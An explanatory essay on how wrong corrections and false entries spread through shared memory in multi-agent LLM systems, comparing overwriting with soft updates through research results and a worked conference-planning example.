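A checker that is sometimes wrong can still improve results if the agent can redo the work. Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (*Catch It Where It Happens*, 2026) used algebra software to test equations while a model was still writing its solution. If an equation failed, the system left it in place and added a note that the line was wrong, with the two values that should have matched. The model then had to find the mistake itself. Accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.0% for Qwen3-30B, from 45.2% to 48.2% for Gemma-4-12B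 and from 23.4% to 24.8% for Qwen3-4B.

The software found a faulty equation in 22% to 72% of the answers that were wrong without it, depending on the model. Of those answers, 21% to 51% came out right with the notes. The software flagged 53% of Qwen3-30B's answers, although only about 38% were wrong without it, so many of the flagged answers would probably have been right anyway. Some of these flags may have been false alarms, and others may have caught slips that the model would have fixed later. Like a soft update, the method keeps the old text, but the verdict in the note is unhedged.

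### How accurate users are

Users' objections to factual claims may be only weak evidence that a model is wrong. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) examined real conversations in which an AI assistant challenged something the user had said. Among users who replied, 23.8% pushed back when the challenge was judged incorrect and 19.3% when it was judged correct. If 20% of such challenges were incorrect, a user's objection would raise the probability that a given challenge was incorrect to only about 24%.

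These correctness labels came from a language model and agreed only moderately with a second model's labels. With the second model's labels, the gap was wider (26.6% against 13.8%), and an objection would raise the probability to about 33%. The conversations were also unusual because Huang selected clear challenges to positions that users already held.

Estimates based on simulated users can overstate how reliable real users are. When GPT-6 Luna played the user in the same conversations, it pushed back against 48.8% of incorrect challenges and 21.1% of correct ones. A designer who estimated r from those replies would probably set it too high and overwrite too readily.

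Users are a much better authority on what they want than on facts. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues collected critical feedback from real conversations, a model judged that only 47.9% of it should apply to everyone who asked the same question. The rest included personal requests, such as one from a user who asked for a pasta recipe and then said it should be vegan. A system can safely overwrite a user's stored preference when that user corrects it, even if it should treat the same user's correction of a date or calculation as a suggestion.

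## How a wrong correction spreads through shared memory

When several agents read the same notes, a wrong correction can mislead all of them. Suppose a team of agents is organising a conference, and its shared notes correctly give the capacity of the hall as 240. A checking model misreads the floor plan and overwrites the figure with 420. The error can then spread in four steps:

1. The new figure replaces the old one, so the notes now read "The hall holds 420 people."
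2. Other agents read the notes. One puts 420 tickets on sale at $50 each, and another orders 420 lunches.
3. A budgeting agent derives a new claim from the ticket count and writes down an expected income of $21,000, when a full hall would bring in only $12,000.
4. An agent that later doubts the capacity finds a ticket count, a lunch order and a budget that all fit 420, and nothing that fits 240.

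Those three entries all come from one misreading, though they look like independent support for 420. A soft update would have kept 240 beside the checker's figure, giving the ticketing agent a reason to look at the floor plan before selling any tickets.

Models rarely question a shared claim that nothing contradicts. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, ran teams of six agents that wrote claims about fictional events to a shared store. A separate model then answered questions using only the store. When the store held one false claim and no true one, the model gave the false answer 97% to 99% of the time. When it also held a true claim, only 15% of answers gave the false value alone, and another 29% gave both values. The share giving only the false value rose to 42% when there were three or more false claims beside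 the true one. In every scenario with a competing true claim, an authoritative source had confirmed the truth, so an old claim that nobody confirms may protect less against a false one.

The same experiment shows how agents make a claim look better supported by restating it. When Li and colleagues stopped agents based on Claude Opus 5 from reading the store, the agents proposed 2.2 claims per run instead of 8.3, but the number of false claims that entered the store hardly changed (28 with reading, 27 without). Reading the store therefore led agents to agree with errors that had come from outside, but to introduce few new ones.

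A derived claim can be harder to recognise than a copy. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) counts an error as adopted only when an agent relies on it as a premise rather than just repeating it. The $21,000 budget entry is an adoption in this sense. It doesn't mention the hall, so a search of the notes for the hall's capacity might miss it.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced errors through 95 failed runs and found a median of five recorded steps between an error's origin and its first visible symptom. Typically, one agent formed a wrong belief and sent it to another, and the belief was then acted on. In 90% of the runs of one system, Magentic-One, the record contained evidence against the error, but no agent used it. But errors don't always grow as agents pass them on. In *Hallucination Cascade* (2026), where each agent worked from the previous one's answer, 54.6% of the claims tracked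 from one agent to the next were corrected or weakened. Another 15.2% were deleted or "overcorrected", which includes true claims that a later agent distorted or removed.

### Five agents and one ruling

Overwriting can also remove the benefit of having several agents. If five agents work independently and each is right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right whenever at least three of them are:

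10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.837

The vote is right 84% of the time. If a checker's ruling overwrites all five answers, the vote is only as accurate as the checker. A checker as accurate as a single agent would lower the group's accuracy from 84% to 70%, while a checker that is right 95% of the time would raise it to 95%. The more accurate the agents are, the more accurate a checker must be to improve on their vote.

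| Accuracy of each agent | Accuracy of the vote, which the ruling must beat |
|---|---|
| 60% | 68% |
| 70% | 84% |
| 80% | 94% |
| 90% | 99% |

These figures assume that the agents make mistakes independently. If five agents with 70% accuracy all gave the same answer on half of the questions, their vote would be right only 77% of the time, so a less accurate checker could improve on it.

*ExComm* limits the damage by sending each ruling only to the agents whose claims clashed. Suppose a question has two possible answers, two of the five agents have written down different ones, and the other three haven't reached the question yet. Without a ruling, the two votes cancel out, and the group is right if at least two of the other three agents are right, which happens 78% of the time. If a wrong ruling overwrites both conflicting answers, the group is right only if all three remaining agents are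 right (34%). If the ruling is right, the group needs only one of those three to be right (97%).

| Accuracy of the ruling | No ruling | Ruling overwrites the two in conflict | Ruling overwrites all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 78% | 72% | 60% |
| 70% | 78% | 78% | 70% |
| 80% | 78% | 85% | 80% |
| 90% | 78% | 91% | 90% |
| 95% | 78% | 94% | 95% |

A targeted ruling helps whenever the checker is more accurate than a single agent. Overwriting everyone's answer helps only if the checker is more than 78% accurate, and beats the targeted ruling only above about 93%. Targeting gives no protection if all five agents have already taken sides, because the ruling then goes to all of them. It also doesn't help if the other three agents read the corrected notes before working on the question.

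A soft update can preserve some of the agents' independence. If five agents have all answered, and each accepts 90% of right rulings and 30% of wrong ones, their vote would be right 84% of the time with a 70% accurate checker and 97% with a 95% accurate one. If the agents always accepted or rejected a ruling together, the figures would be 86% and 96%. More stubborn agents would do worse. Ni found that when the model could see its own reasoning, it accepted 23% of right unexplained corrections and 2% of wrong ones. At those rates, the vote would be right only 91% of the time with the 95% accurate checker, so overwriting would be better.

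### What happens to planted errors

In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested how a wrong entry affects later answers by planting errors in the memory of an assistant that remembers conversations and images. They chose questions that the assistant answered correctly and edited the records it needed, either inserting a plausible wrong value or removing the fact. They then replayed the rest of the conversation, including every later merge of records, and asked the questions again. Because replaying a conversation can change answers by chance, they also ran a control that only reordered the sentences in the same records.

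| Planted error | Cases | Error still in memory at the end | Wrong answers | Wrong answers in the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | 133 | 80% | 45% | 2% |
| Missing fact | 130 | 65% | 28% | 3% |

Wrong values raised the failure rate by 43 percentage points, while missing facts raised it by 25. Of the wrong answers that resulted from wrong values, 97% cited an altered record as evidence. If both the old claim and the correction are doubtful, storing neither may therefore do less harm than storing a wrong value.

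The damage depended heavily on whether the memory held the fact anywhere else. A wrong value raised failures by 68 points when no other record or image supported the right answer, but by only 10 points when one did. This supports keeping the old claim, although the surviving evidence in this test was ordinary memory content, not a disputed claim. Unless told that its answer was wrong, the assistant found no fault in two thirds of the cases with a planted wrong value. Jiang and colleagues planted one error at a time in a single agent's memory, and the same record would reach more readers in a shared memory.

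Agents recover much more often when they can look things up again. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* took successful runs on questions that require combining facts from several articles, corrupted one tool output that the answer depended on, and let the agent continue with uncorrupted tools. Across 3,175 runs with three models, 87.5% of the judged runs still ended with the right answer. Recovery rates were 94% to 98% for GPT-4.1 and 71% to 78% for Llama-3.3-70B.

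In most of these recoveries (54.8% of the judged runs), the agent reached the right answer without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. Agents often noticed missing or irrelevant evidence but usually failed to notice wrong evidence that was fluently written. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) found a similar difference across 1,920 trials with six models. When a tool announced an error, agents recognised that something was wrong 91.3% of the time. When it gave a false value in the normal format, they did so only 58.8% of the time. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong.

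Silent recovery is good enough for a single question, but in a shared memory it leaves the false observation in place for the next agent without a warning. That agent may have a different question and may not be able to call the tool again.

### Right answers from a wrong record

*Right Answers, Wrong States* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much false information a team of agents can retain while still answering correctly. Each agent received part of the facts about a patient or a disaster. One agent's part was misleading, and some of the facts shared with everyone were false. Averaged over seven models and three sets of tasks, the teams answered 64.7% of the questions correctly, but they scored only 43.1% on reconstructing the true shared facts and identified the unreliable agent 14.3% of the time.

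The right answers mostly did not rely on the false facts. On the medical tasks, false facts appeared in 14% to 19% of the explanations for right answers, compared with 61% to 72% of those for wrong answers. To test whether the remaining errors mattered later, Wan and colleagues took 100 cases in which the team had answered correctly but its record still contained false facts, and asked for a broader clinical plan based on that record. In 43 cases, the plan was inconsistent with one made from the true facts. The false facts may not explain all 43, because some plans might differ between two runs even on the same facts. Still, a designer who judges a correction method only by the next answer can miss errors that are still in the record.

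The paper's repair method, ReGround, first compares the agents' private evidence without showing them the shared facts. It identifies the source with the least support, checks each shared fact against the remaining sources, and removes any fact they contradict or don't support. With GPT-5 on one set of medical tasks, the score for the shared record rose from 33.2% to 78.7%, while right answers rose only from 86.2% to 88.9%, so most of the improvement would benefit later questions. ReGround removes claims, as a hard update does, but only after comparing several sources. The main test made this easier because exactly one agent was unreliable. When several were, ReGround still raised performance from 45.2% to 60.8%.

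The researchers also varied when agents saw the shared facts. Seeing them before a discussion helped little when the facts were reliable and consistently did harm when they were corrupted. The same reasoning suggests delaying a doubtful ruling until agents have compared their own evidence, since an early ruling can influence answers that would otherwise be independent.

### Conflicts that disappear without an overwrite

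A team can also lose track of a disagreement without anyone deleting anything. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, planted 73 numerical conflicts in the documents for 11 legal review tasks, such as different revenue figures for the same company in different files. The agents had to write a report on problems in the documents. The study compared three arrangements: a single agent that did everything, a lead agent that could delegate reading to workers, and a lead agent that had to delegate it. Three models did each task twice under each arrangement.

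| | Single agent | Delegation allowed | Delegation required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents read both conflicting figures | 50.2% | 62.8% | 68.7% |
| Both figures reached the lead agent | 50.2% | 54.8% | 24.4% |
| The report flagged the conflict | 16.2% | 24.2% | 13.2% |

With required delegation, agents found the most conflicting pairs but flagged the fewest. Pairs were lost mainly when workers summarised their reading for the lead. The workers had read 301 pairs between them, but their reports included both figures for only 106. A worker that sees only one revenue figure has no reason to think it is disputed, and may leave it out.

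The team flagged conflicts more often when the same worker had read both figures. It flagged 34.2% of these conflicts, compared with 22.5% for a single agent on the same cases. When different workers had read the figures, the team flagged 10.0%, compared with 18.9% for a single agent. Even when separate workers passed both figures to the lead, it flagged only 6 of 35 conflicts. The sample is small, and requiring the lead to delegate also kept it from reading the documents itself, so the results don't isolate the effect of splitting up the reading.

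For a soft update, keeping both claims in one agent's notes isn't enough. A worker whose notes read "240; a checker suggests 420, which may be wrong" might report only one figure to its lead. The lead would then see no conflict, just as after a hard update. To prevent this, the system would have to pass on both claims together.

### When the old error keeps circulating

When a correction is right, appending it leaves a risk that some agents will still act on the old value. Suppose the shared notes wrongly give the capacity as 420, and a checker correctly appends 240 as a suggestion. If ten agents read the notes and each independently has a 90% chance of accepting a right correction, the chance that at least one acts on 420 is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Overwriting 420 with 240 would have removed that risk for any agent that read the notes afterwards. Agents that choose different values can also produce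 inconsistent work, such as 420 tickets and 240 lunches.

In stores that only add entries, incompatible claims can remain available indefinitely, and an agent that reads both has no principled way to choose between them. Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) call this failure *contradiction persistence* in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. Li and colleagues' results show that it matters in practice, since some models gave the false claim even when the true one was in the store.

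*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) simulates a network in which fabricators plant false claims in messages and web articles. Honest agents may remember the claims and republish them in new articles, which other agents find through search and treat as evidence. The false beliefs can then persist after the fabricators withdraw. By that stage, overwriting the original entry or adding a suggestion beside it would reach only the agents that still consult it.

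Delay makes the problem worse. Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, simulated an assistant that received 24 facts, six of them wrong, and stored conclusions based on them. The researchers later corrected the wrong facts. The assistant answered 90.7% of the affected questions correctly when they left an outdated conclusion in memory, and 99.6% when they also removed it. The longer they waited before correcting a fact, the more conclusions the assistant had based on it. A soft update that leaves a conflict unresolved for weeks can therefore do harm even if the agents eventually choose the right claim.

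### Tracing and withdrawing a bad entry

Margalit and colleagues built a shared memory service, MemClaw, that tries to limit both kinds of damage. Each entry records who wrote it, who may read it, which entry it came from and whether it is still current. An agent can trace a suspicious entry by following the links back to the original source, and can withdraw a bad one by writing a contradicting entry about the same item. The service links the new entry to the old one and marks the old one as outdated, so searches for active entries skip it. The old entry stays in the store and can be recovered.

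The developers tested the service themselves:

- **Tracing.** They wrote 50 chains of four linked entries each, such as an observation, a hypothesis, a fix and a check. The service reconstructed all 50 with the right authors.
- **Withdrawal.** They wrote 200 pairs of contradictory claims. Both claims entered the store in 90 cases, and in all 90 the newer one replaced the older.
- **Reach.** A new entry was visible to agents on the same team in 117 of 120 checks and to other teams in none of 80. But in a separate test, 72 of 164 searches returned entries from outside the searcher's permitted range.

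Withdrawal failed mainly because a near-duplicate filter rejected 206 of the 400 writes before the service could compare them for contradictions. "The hall holds 240 people" and "The hall holds 420 people" are almost the same text, so the filter can reject a correction as a duplicate. Repetitive wording in the test probably caused some of the rejections. The developers suggest checking for contradictions before filtering out duplicates.

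Even when withdrawal works, it can withdraw the wrong claim. In these tests the newer entry took precedence, as under last-write-wins, so a false correction would mark the true claim as outdated. New entries also spread quickly. In a test of eight entries, a teammate's first search found each one, typically within a second of the write. The service lets a team reverse a bad correction, but someone has to notice it first, and by then other agents may have used it.

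Reversing the consequences is harder. The tracing test followed links from a conclusion back to its source, but a team that discovers a false capacity needs to find every ticket count and budget built on it. Margalit and colleagues did not test this reverse search, which would also depend on agents recording their sources. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the Qwen agents never declared that a claim rested on a shared one. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, recommends linking every action to the records that justified it. It also warns that systems lose these links when they condense their memories, and that removing an entry and everything derived from it remains a largely unsolved problem.

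Chae and colleagues found that the links between memories and conclusions don't have to be complete. In their simulation, a model recorded which memories materially supported each conclusion. In the longest chains it captured only about half of the true dependencies, yet across all chain lengths its links led to 95% to 100% of the conclusions that had become wrong. The same number of randomly chosen links led to about two thirds. The model's links worked because they nearly always included enough support to establish the conclusion. If a conclusion requires only that one of two halls is free, and the notes link it to hall A, an error about hall B doesn't affect it. Only about a quarter of dependent conclusions needed repair, so withdrawing them all would have meant redoing a lot of sound work.

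But every correction in that simulation was right. The repair procedure makes stored conclusions agree with the corrected fact, whether or not that fact is true. If someone wrongly corrected the number to 420, the procedure would recompute the ticket count, the lunches and the budget, spreading the error further than a plain overwrite would. One safeguard is to mark dependent entries as doubtful before changing them. *PACMI* (2026), which traces the consequences of news such as a hotel selling out, includes a "needs verification" status between active and retired entries.

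Restoring the notes also doesn't undo what agents have already done. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) paused agents that had entered a wrong value while filling in a plan, then let another model take over. The new model got 66% of upcoming entries right when a note identified the mistake and gave the right value, compared with 51% when the note was uninformative. When the researchers instead rewrote the history to show the agent entering the right value, but left the wrong one in the plan, the share fell from 50% to 44%. The note and the rewritten history also appeared to come from different speakers, which may explain part of the gap. In the conference example, an agent that restores the capacity to 240 should also record that the team has sold 420 tickets, because 180 ticket holders still have no seat.
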